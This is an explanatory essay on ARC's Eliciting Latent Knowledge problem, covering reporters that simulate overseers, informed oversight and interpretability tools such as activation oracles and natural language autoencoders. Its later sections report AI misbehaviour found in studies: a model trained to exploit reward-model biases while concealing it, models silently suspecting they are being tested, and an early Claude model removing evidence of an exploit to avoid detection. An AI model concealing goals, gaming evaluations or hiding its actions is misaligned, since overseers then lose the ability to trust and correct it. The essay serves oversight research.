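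The last assumption rules out the reply that overseers could start with crude attacks and work up to subtle ones. In the transistor lesson, people first noticed rare memory errors and then found their cause. If the early steps of an undetectable attack never produce anything noticeable, overseers have no similar clue to investigate. These are strong assumptions, and the Alignment Research Center says only that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". But the assumptions don't all have to hold in typical cases, because a search through enough plans can find the rare ones where they do.

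The simulator must also be able to match all the labels with a feasible amount of computation. The difficulty of the inference determines whether it can, and whether it would need less computation than the direct translator.

### Could science keep up?

Most of the argument depends on the claim that doing science may yield less knowledge than gradient descent for the same computation. Christiano and colleagues support this with an analogy to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They compare training a more powerful future version of AlphaFold with training a model that can also break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They think it very plausible that training the explaining model would take significantly more computation. In such a future, the best way to understand biology might be to train large networks on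 biological data, and humans might know little about those networks except that their predictions were good.

For example, suppose teaching humans everything the predictor knows takes ten times the resources used to train it, and developers can devote only a tenth of those training resources to teaching. If every fact takes the same resources to teach, the overseer learns 1% of what the predictor knows. The assistants can choose which 1% to teach, and they would presumably start with cameras and burglary rather than protein folding. But they can prioritize a fact only if they have some idea that it matters.

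The analogy makes the claim plausible, but it is an intuition, not a measurement. It may also overstate what the assistants need to do. To label a theft correctly, an operator needs to know that certain actions freeze the camera picture, but not why. People used willow bark against pain long before anyone could explain how it worked. For the vault, a fairer comparison might be a model that finds exploitable effects and demonstrates them, which could need far fewer resources than one that explains them. The breaker can answer that somebody would still have to find each effect among an enormous number of possible action sequences, and that a demonstration doesn't help if nobody can check afterwards whether the diamond is still there.

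Christiano and colleagues also say that either science or gradient descent could be the more efficient way to acquire a given kind of knowledge. They suggest that a deep change in physics, such as a predictor that models the world as vibrating strings while humans model it as particles, is an unusually good candidate for a case where science is more efficient, because scientists could work out how the new structures make up the old ones. This slightly weakens the transistor attack as an example, since it depends on physics that humans don't know and so may be one of the easier cases for the assistants.

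Christiano and colleagues worry far more about messy differences. A predictor might mix rules about how to think with beliefs about the world, or reason directly from a tangle of correlations that captures something real but doesn't divide into levels such as atoms, molecules and cells. Such knowledge might have no short explanation, so even an assistant that understood it perfectly might be unable to teach a human any of it in a reasonable time. But they also find it plausible that AI systems will mostly think in familiar concepts, and they say they don't know enough to be confident either way.

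The builder could still win this round by showing that groups of humans doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can learn. Christiano and colleagues say that such an argument would undermine the counterexample and be a legitimate move in the game. They already expect humans to understand the missing facts eventually, so the argument would also have to show that humans can do so within the time and resources a developer has for labeling the training data.

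They do not see how the builder would make this argument. Whenever the builder asks whether humans could learn some feature of the world by a particular method, the breaker can answer "no", and the builder then has to find a contradiction among the breaker's answers. The breaker never has to name a fact that gradient descent learns easily and science does not. This suits a game about worst cases, but it means the central premise stands mainly because nobody has refuted it. If science could always match gradient descent with similar resources, the ten deployment thefts in the table could become training cases, and the assisted-overseer simulator would have to report them correctly to keep its perfect score.

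The humans in this argument learn by studying the world and never look inside the predictor, although it already contains the facts they are missing.

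## Helping the overseer read the predictor's internals

A fact can be far harder to discover than to understand once somebody points it out. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a story about aliens who simulate our universe and give us the code, a computer that can run it, and the program that turns the results into video of people. Human science might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules of the simulation. With the code, people could stop the simulation at any step, compare its numbers with the video, and perhaps learn within a few years which numbers stand for what. Once somebody found the right interpretation, it might be so obvious that everything would "click into place".

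An overseer who can examine the predictor is in a similar position. For example, the regularity that makes the vault's camera repeat old frames involves thousands of electrical signals, and the assistants ran out of time looking for it in the building. Gradient descent already found it while training the predictor. If the assistants studied the predictor instead, they could run it on thousands of action sequences and look for an internal quantity that rises whenever the forecast video is about to repeat itself. They would only have to notice that the predictor represents a camera fault, without explaining the signals.

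### Finding the right correspondence

To use what they find, the humans need a correspondence, which is a rule for calculating the value of each node in the human net from values inside the predictor. The right one would give them the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues hope that people could recognise it quickly, and that developers could turn this ability into a loss function for the reporter. But the researchers want to describe how people would tell that a correspondence is correct for any net they might face, even if the procedure took too long to run. They have no such description, which they admit puts them "back to square one". The humans have some labelled cases and a net that predicts very well, but a naive search for a correspondence that fits the labels may find a human simulator.

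Suppose the predictor stores the contents of every point in the vault and, separately, what the camera will show. The assistants check both records against 1,000 cases in which everybody knows where the diamond is, and both match every time. A staged theft with a photograph over the lens would rule out the camera record. But the predictor may also store what a careful inspector would conclude, and that record would keep matching until somebody staged a theft that the inspector missed.

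The humans might have better evidence than labels. In earlier work on oversight, Christiano argued that a correct correspondence between the predictor's internals and the world explains both why the predictor follows its rules and why those rules lead to good forecasts. If certain numbers represent the positions of objects, the rules for changing them express familiar facts, such as that a diamond in a robber's pack moves with the pack. The rules would make no sense under an arbitrary reading of the same numbers. Christiano called this argument speculative, and it seems weakest where ARC most needs it, in distinguishing facts about the diamond from an inspector's conclusions. Numbers that track those conclusions also change in sensible ways, so someone who mistook them for the facts might not notice the error.

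The predictor might also contain nothing that corresponds neatly to a diamond. An ontology is the set of basic things and properties that a model uses to describe the world, and an ontology mismatch is a difference between the predictor's ontology and the human's. For example, people might think in terms of solid objects while the predictor represents only atoms. Or the predictor might forecast human affairs from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any one person believes. It would still forecast what each person will say, so some translation into human concepts must be possible, but nobody could find it by looking for the part that represents a person's opinions.

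Imitative generalization has this difficulty. The strategy uses a computer to search over possible changes to the human Bayes net. A learned model estimates what humans with AI help would predict after each change, and the search keeps the change that gives the best predictions. This might be as efficient as gradient descent, and it would work well if the best change added nodes for transistors and left the nodes for "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, the best net has no node for either, and the humans who adopt it can predict the video but can't tell where the diamond is.

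ARC calls the task of finding the correspondence "ontology identification", at least for predictors that work like a Bayes net. In 2021, ARC was unsure whether this task made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

### Knowing everything the model knows

Before ARC's report, Christiano had worked on a closely related problem called informed oversight. An overseer who trains an AI by scoring its work needs to know whatever the AI knows that bears on the score, and being smarter than the AI doesn't guarantee this. For example, an overseer with excellent literary judgement may give a high score to a story the AI copied from an obscure book, because the overseer hasn't read the book.

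Christiano's name for the property that would solve the problem is universality. Roughly, an overseer is universal if a developer would rely on the overseer's beliefs no matter what the developer learned about the beliefs of the model. To make this precise, write E for the developer's expectations, E_A for the overseer's and E_M for the model's. The overseer dominates the model if, for every bounded quantity X and every reasonably simple piece of information Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

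E[X | Φ(E_A, E_M)] = E[E_A[X] | Φ(E_A, E_M)]

In words, the developer's best estimate of X always equals their best estimate of what the overseer believes about X. Let X be 1 if the diamond is gone and 0 if it is safe. Suppose the developer learns that the overseer puts the chance of a theft at 2% and that the predictor's internals imply 98%. If the developer's estimate is then 2%, the developer must think the overseer has already considered the predictor's evidence and judged it unconvincing. If the predictor's figure raises the developer's estimate to 60%, the predictor seems to have information that the overseer lacks, and the overseer doesn't dominate the predictor.

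A predictor doesn't state its beliefs, so someone has to ascribe them to it. For example, one might infer from a chess program's moves that it values a rook above a knight. Christiano asked that the overseer dominate the model under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs. A way of ascribing beliefs is reasonable if it doesn't itself do the reasoning needed to reach them. A program that answers "yes" to every question, for instance, doesn't thereby know that Fermat's last theorem is true. Christiano also wanted the overseer to be only slightly more powerful than the model, to keep the approach competitive. In the practical version, the overseer may use the model's weights and activations as hints.

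A universal overseer would defeat the counterexample about gradient descent and science, because the overseer would recognise the ten deployment thefts in the earlier table whenever the predictor did. Operators could then add such thefts to the training data with the right labels.

The definition describes success but gives no method for achieving it. Christiano was fairly hopeful about models that reason by deduction or by simulating physics. An overseer could check the axioms or physical laws against the training data, then follow the reasoning to its conclusions. He worried much more about opaque computations that "just work". An overseer can easily learn that such a computation predicts well, but finding out what its intermediate numbers mean requires a correspondence, which ARC doesn't know how to find.

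### Building a predictor that people can read

One proposal sent to ARC would change the predictor instead of searching for a correspondence. Developers would add a term to the training loss that favours internals people can interpret. In a deliberately cartoonish version, the predictor scores higher if researchers find its network easier to probe and discover more interesting things in it. A network with identifiable neurons for diamonds and robbers would score higher than one whose neurons match nothing familiar.

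ARC's researchers replied that restricting the predictor's concepts might not be competitive, since a less comprehensible predictor might forecast better. They distinguished this from making the reporter more expensive. If the predictor costs 100 units to train and the reporter costs 10, doubling the reporter's cost raises the total from 110 to 120, or about 9%, and doesn't affect the forecasts. Restricting the predictor's concepts could make the forecasts worse, by an amount nobody knows in advance.

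Christiano also objected that a reward for interesting findings could produce neurons that look interesting but have nothing to do with the forecasts. Researchers would have to define the right connection between the neurons and the forecasts. Christiano thought if they managed it, most of the credit would belong to their progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

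The objection about performance is decisive only under ARC's worst-case rules. ARC's researchers accepted that the proposal might work in practice if the loss of performance was small and developers agreed not to build the scarier kind of predictor. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) similarly trains a language model so that its activations are easier to decode. It measures the drop in performance as a "tax", the model's loss on held-out text minus that of a control. Whether the approach is practical depends largely on the size of this tax. A tax near zero would remove the commercial reason to prefer an unreadable model of the same size, but the tax might grow as models come to rely on concepts that people lack.

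### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Chess allows a direct test of whether experts can learn something new from a network's internals. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (PNAS, 2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones. They treated each direction as a possible concept and kept it only if examples of it improved a weaker network's play and it seemed to be missing from human games. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the chosen concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

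This is encouraging for ARC's hope, since the players did not have to discover the ideas by playing millions of games. But four players is a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. A more important limitation is that Schut and colleagues discarded any concept a weaker network couldn't learn from examples, and ARC is worried about exactly the knowledge that is hard to teach. Chess also lacks the hardest part of the vault problem, because the grandmasters could see every piece and never had to decide whether it was really there. A strong program can also check a surprising move by playing it out.

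### Models that put activations into words

Other researchers have trained language models to read another model's internals. When a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) builds on LatentQA, an earlier method that trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. The trained model, called an activation oracle, is close to ARC's reporter in design.

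The oracle receives a question along with some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the method adds an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length as h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation, yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and requests for up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. The correct answers came from the source text, so nobody had to know in advance what the activations meant. Training took only ten hours on one H100 chip for a model with 8 billion parameters.

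They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models play the game Taboo, giving hints about a word such as "moon" without saying it. The word appears nowhere in the prompt, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from a model with a secret. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow a coded instruction without revealing it, the figures were 59% and 52%. Methods that need no access to the internals, such as getting the model to complete the phrase "The secret is", did at least as well as the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret.

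### Reading or guessing?

A fluent answer about an activation may not come from the activation, because the explaining model can work out what the input text was and then answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on questions such as which currency a country uses. They gave one copy of a Llama model the activations, using LatentQA training, and another copy only the text and the question. Both averaged 64% over six kinds of question. With a Ministral model, the copy that saw only the text and the question scored higher, 68% to 61%. Earlier work had used these questions as a benchmark, but a high score on them is not evidence that a method extracts anything beyond the input text.

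They next taught a model facts about invented people and asked a second model to read those facts from the first model's activations. The table gives the accuracy of the LatentQA method with Llama models.

| What the studied model had learned | Accuracy on home country | Accuracy on favourite food |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the person's name | 72% | 19% |
| The same attributes, shuffled between people | 3% | 3% |
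| Invented people with invented attributes | 0% | 0% |

The explaining model did well only where it could guess a country from a name. Li and colleagues also reversed the experiment by teaching the invented facts only to the explaining model. The studied model had not learned any of them, so the explaining model should have scored zero, but it produced them between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. This is much like the failure ARC describes, except that the answers come from what the explaining model itself had learned rather than from a simulated human's beliefs.

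These experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters and a narrow set of training questions. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles with more varied training do recover biographical facts that a model learned in fine-tuning and that the prompt doesn't mention. The Taboo result is also hard to explain as guesswork from the prompt. It seems that explaining models can read some information from activations, but a particular answer may not depend on the activations at all.

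Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make the guessing harder. They split a model's written reasoning in two, took activations from the first part, and had Claude write questions about the second part whose answers were not evident from the text of the first. Training on these questions, along with smaller changes, raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. They also found that some poor results for the original oracles came from the way researchers had measured them. On one test for flattery, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "No". But it gave "Yes" a higher probability for a flattering case than for an honest one 83% of the time.

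On another task, the oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when it saw only the last activation and 2.10 when it saw the last 50, which was better than the same language model scored with the full text. Invented answers remain common. Bauer and colleagues suggest asking the oracle each question ten times and keeping only answers that at least eight samples agree on. On Taboo, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter. Such a filter could give an overseer more confidence in some answers, but it wouldn't catch an oracle that makes the same mistake every time.

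### Explanations trained by reconstruction

Activation oracles need training questions with known answers, and for the facts that matter most to ARC nobody knows the answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic avoid this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Their system has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a short English text z, and a reconstructor sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the squared error L small. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

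FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Researchers have already learned things about their own models from these explanations. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations repeatedly mentioned that the user was probably a Russian speaker, well before the model wrote any Russian. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The team also applied the method to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. On 10 of them, more than 5% of transcripts contained an explanation suggesting that the model thought it was being tested, and on 7 of those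 10 the model never mentioned this in its output. When the team made the prompts more realistic, these signs of suspicion stayed level or became rarer. Anthropic's researchers now commonly use the method before releasing models, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In one audit, an early Claude Mythos Preview removed evidence of an exploit, and the method described this as an attempt to avoid detection.

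Reconstruction does not seem to supply the test that ARC is looking for, even though a text must contain enough information to recover the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can be enough to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Training requires only that the two halves of the system agree on a code, and a code can identify an activation without describing it, as a library's shelf mark identifies a book.

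Before its main training, the verbalizer usually learns to imitate another model's guesses about what the studied model is thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced those guesses with entirely implausible statements in an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The resulting system reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. This is a small example of ARC's problem of the wrong correspondence. Two readings of the same network fit almost equally well, and training reaches the sensible one mainly because it starts nearby. If the starting guesses come from a model that thinks in human concepts, the verbalizer might describe an alien concept as the nearest familiar one.

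A stronger check is to edit the text and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations that mentioned a reward for even numbers and changed "reward" to "penalty". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. The model had been giving even numbers against the user's request, and it became much more likely to give odd ones. In a poem, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation changed the planned rhyme about half the time. If the words had been an arbitrary code, edits based on their ordinary meaning should not have worked.

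The explanations still contain many false details. Claims about the general theme of a text are right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurs at several tokens is more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during Anthropic's training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, attribute the problem partly to the reward. Two explanations that fit different ranges of activations can get the same reward if those ranges have the same average. They trained the verbalizer on the whole range instead. In three model families, this slowed the growth of invented claims and kept the explanations as useful.

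The experiment closest to ELK used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers trained it on fake documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, then trained it to exploit 47 of those biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without seeing any of the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably done. But the autoencoder's verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it may already have contained information about the fake study, as the explaining model did in Li and colleagues' reversed test. The choice of layer also mattered, because autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but never the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

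Comparing two models can also show what one of them has learned. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of Taboo models and put the difference into words. This revealed the secret word for most of the models.

In all the experiments with planted secrets, people could already put the secret into words. A Taboo word or a fake Oxford study has an English description because it entered the model through English text. The vault's camera fault may have no such description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the similar possibility that a model might be unable to express some of what it represents in language, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, even though other techniques can detect it. An overseer could still learn that something unusual was happening,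 and for the vault that might be enough to reject a plan.

Reading the predictor this way is also slow. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Consulting an overseer who relied on such explanations would take a lot of time and computation. Simulating that overseer might also take a lot of computation, because the reporter would have to reproduce the reading of the predictor as well as the human's conclusions.

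## When simulating the assisted overseer is cheap

If two reporters answer every training question correctly, the labels cannot decide between them, but a regularizer can. Training then minimises

total loss = average error on the labels + λ × cost of the reporter

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the assisted-overseer simulator and the direct translator both make no errors, the cheaper one has the lower total loss, however small λ is.

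### Two kinds of cost

Christiano and colleagues consider penalising the reporter's description length and its computation. Description length is the amount of information needed to specify the reporter. Developers could penalise it by adding up the squares of the reporter's parameters, or limit it indirectly by stopping training early. Computation is the work the reporter does to answer one question. Developers could time each answer, but in practice they would calculate the work from the reporter's architecture, so that gradient descent can reduce it.

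Both penalties seem at first to favour the direct translator. A simulator has to contain the overseer's whole model of the world, a method of inference, and a way to extract the observations from the predictor. The translator only has to specify how the predictor represents each human concept. Developers could widen the gap by training a reporter to answer a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, because the translator would then need only a few concepts while the simulator would still need the whole model.

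The computation looks just as lopsided. *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* writes the answer of an idealised human as

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

where q is the question, ω is what the human observes, s is a possible course of events, and O(s) is what the human would observe if s happened. The human works out how probable each course of events is, given the observations, and answers from the result. Working out those probabilities is the expensive step. A simulator has to do it or approximate it for every question, while a translator can start from what the predictor has already concluded.

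Favouring short programs can also conflict with favouring fast ones, because a program that tries every possibility may be short but extremely slow. Levin complexity, a standard way to combine the two, adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time. Taking 2,000 times as long to run therefore adds only about 11 bits to a reporter's score. If real training favours short programs over fast ones to a similar degree, a simulator's slowness won't rule it out unless developers penalise running time directly.

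### How the costs grow with the predictor

Christiano and colleagues argue that neither penalty is enough. The simulator's complexity and running time depend on the overseer's model, but the translator's can grow with the size of the predictor. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents solid objects, a fairly simple function may find the people. If it instead represents molecules, then atoms, then physical fields, the function may have to become more complicated at each step. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper bound on this complexity, so for a large enough predictor the simulator would be simpler. The translator can also become slower than the simulator. In a predictor with 10¹³ nodes, answering almost any question might require looking at a great many of them, and even a trivial operation on each would add up to a long running time.

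They admit the example is unrealistic and could not continue forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. They also think the messiness of real networks may change the size at which the trouble starts. As a caricature, a method that works for tidy Bayes nets with up to a billion parameters might work for a messy network with up to a trillion, because most of the trillion would not belong to a single model of the world. The argument shows that a crossover is possible but gives no estimate of the size at which it would occur.

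### The Game of Life

ARC makes the comparison more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. In the example, the grid is the whole physical world. The predictor models individual cells, while humans see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells.

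Humans explain these counts with a short list of objects. One has size five and moves diagonally, and another has size 13 and moves in a straight line. Humans also know some regularities, for example that an "active" region emits the size-five object on 2% of steps. They don't know that each object is a particular pattern of cells.

Suppose somebody asks for the probability that a given object will be at a given place and time. The translator looks up the cell pattern for that object. It then checks each grid history to which the predictor assigns some probability, and adds up the probabilities of those in which the pattern appears at that place and time. The simulator takes only the counts from each history, works out what a human would infer from them, and averages the human's probabilities.

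As the objects grow to include more cells, the translator's length and running time both grow in proportion to the number of cells, because it has to store every cell of a pattern and check each one when searching for that pattern. The human's rules describe how whole objects behave, and Christiano and colleagues expect them to grow more slowly. They also assume that human observations become coarser as the objects become larger, so that the time for human inference grows more slowly too.

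They give no growth rates. As an invented example, suppose the translator needs c steps to check for an object of c cells and the simulator needs 1,000 × √c steps.

| Cells in the object | Translator's steps | Simulator's steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 100 million | 100 million | 10 million |

With these numbers, the simulator needs less computation above a million cells. If human inference were 1,000 times harder, so that the simulator needed 1,000,000 × √c steps, the crossover would move to a trillion cells. The simulator might therefore need less computation only for predictors too large for people to build.

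The argument depends heavily on the assumption about coarser observations. If the blocks stayed the same size, an object covering 100 million squares would fill 100 blocks and one ten times as large would fill 1,000, so just reading the counts would take ten times as long. The translator might also need less computation, since a large pattern made of repeated parts has a short description, and a sample of its cells might be enough to recognise it. ARC doesn't discuss these possibilities. Under its rules, it needs only one possible world in which the assumptions hold.

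The example also suggests that penalizing length is less promising than penalizing running time. The rules of the grid fit in a sentence, so a predictor can have a short description and still keep track of a vast number of cells. A translator for large objects could then be longer than the predictor, which Christiano and colleagues consider the worst case for ELK. The translator's running time seems easier to bound, because a translator that looks at each of the predictor's values once should do little more work than the predictor did in calculating them.

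### What AI help adds

The humans in the Game of Life example have no AI assistants. An assisted overseer may draw on more stored knowledge, a new investigation of each case, and readings of the predictor's internals. ARC doesn't estimate how much computation it would take to simulate each of these, so what follows about them is inference, and the numbers are invented.

Knowledge is the easiest thing to simulate. The assistants might spend years discovering the transistor effect, but the simulator only has to contain the result. If the overseer's model takes 10 billion bits to describe and the effect takes another million, the simulator becomes 0.01% longer. The years of research therefore do little to favor the translator over the simulator.

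The total amount the overseer knows matters more. If overseers always learned a fixed share of what the predictor knows, the simulator's length would grow in proportion to the predictor's knowledge, and a larger predictor would not automatically favour the simulator. But if the teaching budget grew only with the square root of the predictor's cost, as in the earlier example, the overseer's knowledge would probably fall further behind the predictor's, and the simulator would stay comparatively small.

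The simulator may not have to store a full model of the overseer. A predictor that forecasts what people will do in front of a camera must already model people, and a reporter attached to it could reuse that model. Suppose the translator takes 6 billion bits and a model of the overseer takes 10 billion. If the simulator can reuse 9 billion of those from the predictor, it needs only 1 billion of its own, plus instructions for locating the rest, and so takes fewer bits than the translator.

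Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* was written with this kind of borrowing in mind, and looks for ways to remove training's bias towards predicting human answers. The later ARC report treats borrowing as a secondary problem, because even if developers prevented it, the reporter could build its own model of humans, which might still be simpler than translation. Borrowing may also be less useful to the reporter when the human has AI help. A predictor trained on footage of a vault would learn about guards and burglars, but it might not already have a model of an expert working with thousands of AI assistants.

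### Replaying an investigation or predicting its result

For a difficult case, the assistants may hold debates, check logs and run tests before the overseer gives a label. Suppose that repeating this investigation would take as much computation as running the predictor 1,000 times, and that translation takes half as much as a single run. A reporter that repeated the investigation for every question would then use 2,000 times as much computation as the translator.

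But a reporter only has to predict how the investigation would turn out. An experienced doctor can often guess a test result by glancing at the patient, and a reporter might learn which action sequences lead the overseer to conclude that the diamond is gone. If such a shortcut takes 0.1 passes, the simulator needs a fifth as much computation as the translator.

If a shortcut makes mistakes, how likely training is to favor it depends on λ. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 training cases need an assisted human. If the shortcut gets half of those 20 wrong and everything else right, and each error has a loss of 1, its average loss is 0.01. The table adds the computation penalty at two values of λ. ARC's sample code uses the larger value.

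| Reporter | Training errors | Passes per question | Total loss, λ = 0.1 | Total loss, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator that replays everything | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Simulator with an imperfect shortcut | 10 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| Simulator with a perfect shortcut | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Direct translator | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The translator beats the imperfect shortcut only if λ is below 0.025. With a stronger penalty, the shortcut's saving in computation outweighs its ten errors. The penalty on computation removes the slow simulator, but it can backfire by favoring a fast, slightly inaccurate one. No value of λ helps against a perfect shortcut, which makes no errors and uses less computation than the translator.

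A reporter could also combine the two methods by trying the shortcut first and replaying the investigation whenever the result is uncertain. If it replays a fraction p of cases, it uses 0.1 + 1,000p passes on average. That is less than half a pass only if p is below 0.0004, so the shortcut would have to settle more than 9,996 of every 10,000 cases.

Iterated amplification relies on a single model being able to reproduce the result of a much longer process. If such methods produce capable assistants, as ARC optimistically assumes, then a model is also more likely to be able to simulate the assisted overseer with little compute. Still, the imitation may not always take less compute than translation. It might be accurate only on familiar cases, or it might itself need a large model.

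Some investigations probably have no general shortcut. Irving and colleagues showed that perfectly played debates could settle any question in PSPACE, and nobody knows a fast method for answering all of them. But the labels for a vault may involve much more regular questions, such as whether a familiar kind of attack has frozen the camera.

Even without a shortcut, a large enough predictor can reverse the preference for translation. If the overseer's investigation stays the same while one pass of the predictor comes to require 2,000 times as much compute, replaying the investigation falls from 1,000 passes to half a pass, the same as translation. If the predictor grows further and translation still takes half a pass, the full replay uses less compute. This may never happen if developers make the assistants more powerful as the predictor grows, or if the investigation itself requires running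 the predictor.

### Reusing the predictor's work

The translator can use little compute because the predictor has already computed, for example, what will freeze the camera picture. The simulator has only the observations, so it has to find the cause again. Suppose that checking one possible attack takes 0.001 passes. Checking every attack the overseer knows of then takes 0.1 passes if there are 100 and 1,000 passes if there are a million. If translation takes half a pass, this exhaustive search uses less compute only when the overseer knows of fewer than 500 attacks.

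Christiano and colleagues think the translator's advantage might last as the systems grow, since a larger predictor does more inference for the translator to reuse. They still have a counterexample, because the inference problems in the training data may not be very hard. If exact inference in the human's model were feasible, it would take a fixed amount of computation, and translation would eventually take more than that.

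ARC's example of an encrypted message shows that exact inference isn't feasible in general. But the predictor probably can't decrypt the message either, in which case both reporters get the question wrong and have the same loss, so the translator has no advantage.

A hard problem therefore helps the translator only if the predictor has solved it. The possible cases are as follows.

| | A cheap search of the overseer's model finds the cause | Only a very long search finds it |
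|---|---|---|
| The predictor has found the cause | Both reporters can answer correctly | Only the translator can answer correctly at a low cost |
| The predictor has not found the cause | Only the simulator can answer correctly | Neither can answer correctly at a reasonable cost |

The predictor's computation is also limited, so it can solve a problem that is too hard for the simulator only if it has another way to find the answer. For example, an operator might encrypt a message with a key typed out of sight. The predictor might have learned that faint vibrations in the picture reveal what the operator typed, although no human knows this. It could then recover the message, and the translator could report it. A simulator without knowledge of the vibrations would have to try an astronomical number of encryption keys. Because the operator wrote the message and can label the case correctly,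 the simulator would either make an error or incur an enormous penalty for computation.

This example goes beyond ARC's, and one weakness is that a reporter might learn the trick with the vibrations and otherwise remain a simulator. Christiano and colleagues describe the general difficulty. Training would need hard enough inference problems, and translation would have to be a better way to save time than any other change to the simulator. They can't rule out that a clever dataset could achieve this, and they are more hopeful here than they were about their previous counterexamples. They also think the hardest part of the problem would be solved if the reporter that needs the least computation had to contain a direct translator as one of its parts, even if that reporter wasn't fully honest.

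### An overseer who reads the predictor

Simulating the overseer might turn into translating what the predictor knows if the assistants can read the predictor's internals. Suppose they have found an internal quantity that rises whenever the camera is about to repeat old frames. The overseer checks this quantity for each plan and, when it is high, labels the diamond "gone".

A reporter could predict these labels by repeating the assistants' examination, but with a verbalizer like Anthropic's, examining 100 activations would require generating about 50,000 tokens. The reporter could instead try to infer the reading from the video and the actions, but because the video looks normal, it would have to repeat much of the predictor's inference. It would be far easier to look at the quantity itself, which is what a direct translator does for this question.

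So if the overseer reads the internals correctly, translating what the model knows may be the way to predict the overseer's verdict with the least computation. ARC does not make this argument, but a formal result suggests something similar. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a human who receives a linear map from a model's features to human concepts. The human's beliefs then match the model's, and the ambiguity in the human's feedback disappears.

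The result assumes the correspondence that ARC does not know how to find. A linear map is also an easy case, since it needs only 10 million numbers to translate 10,000 model features into 1,000 human concepts. ARC worries about translations with many layers of complicated functions. The same work finds that the ambiguity can disappear even when the human understands only some cases, as long as those cases vary enough. Under such favourable assumptions, ordinary labels might be enough without any special method for reading the model's internals.

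In practice, an overseer would probably read some quantities correctly and overlook others. The reporter that needs the least computation might then translate the quantity that tracks the repeated frames but still simulate the overseer for swapped diamonds.

The reporter might also avoid running the predictor altogether. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar shortcut in their analysis of how a bad reporter could pass consistency checks. If the human's model has size N and the predictor has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N might reveal enough of the human's mistakes. If compute is proportional to size, the reporter could run that model a billion times with 0.2% of the compute needed to run the predictor once. The smaller model would lack most of the predictor's knowledge, but it might still be good enough to match the training labels.

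### What it would take to rule out the simulator

The Alignment Research Center accepts that a simulator of the limit of repeated assistance may need too much computation, or may be harmless because it is always right. Showing that it needs too much computation would require "some novel argument about why it is complex", and the complexity would have to matter for predicting the training labels.

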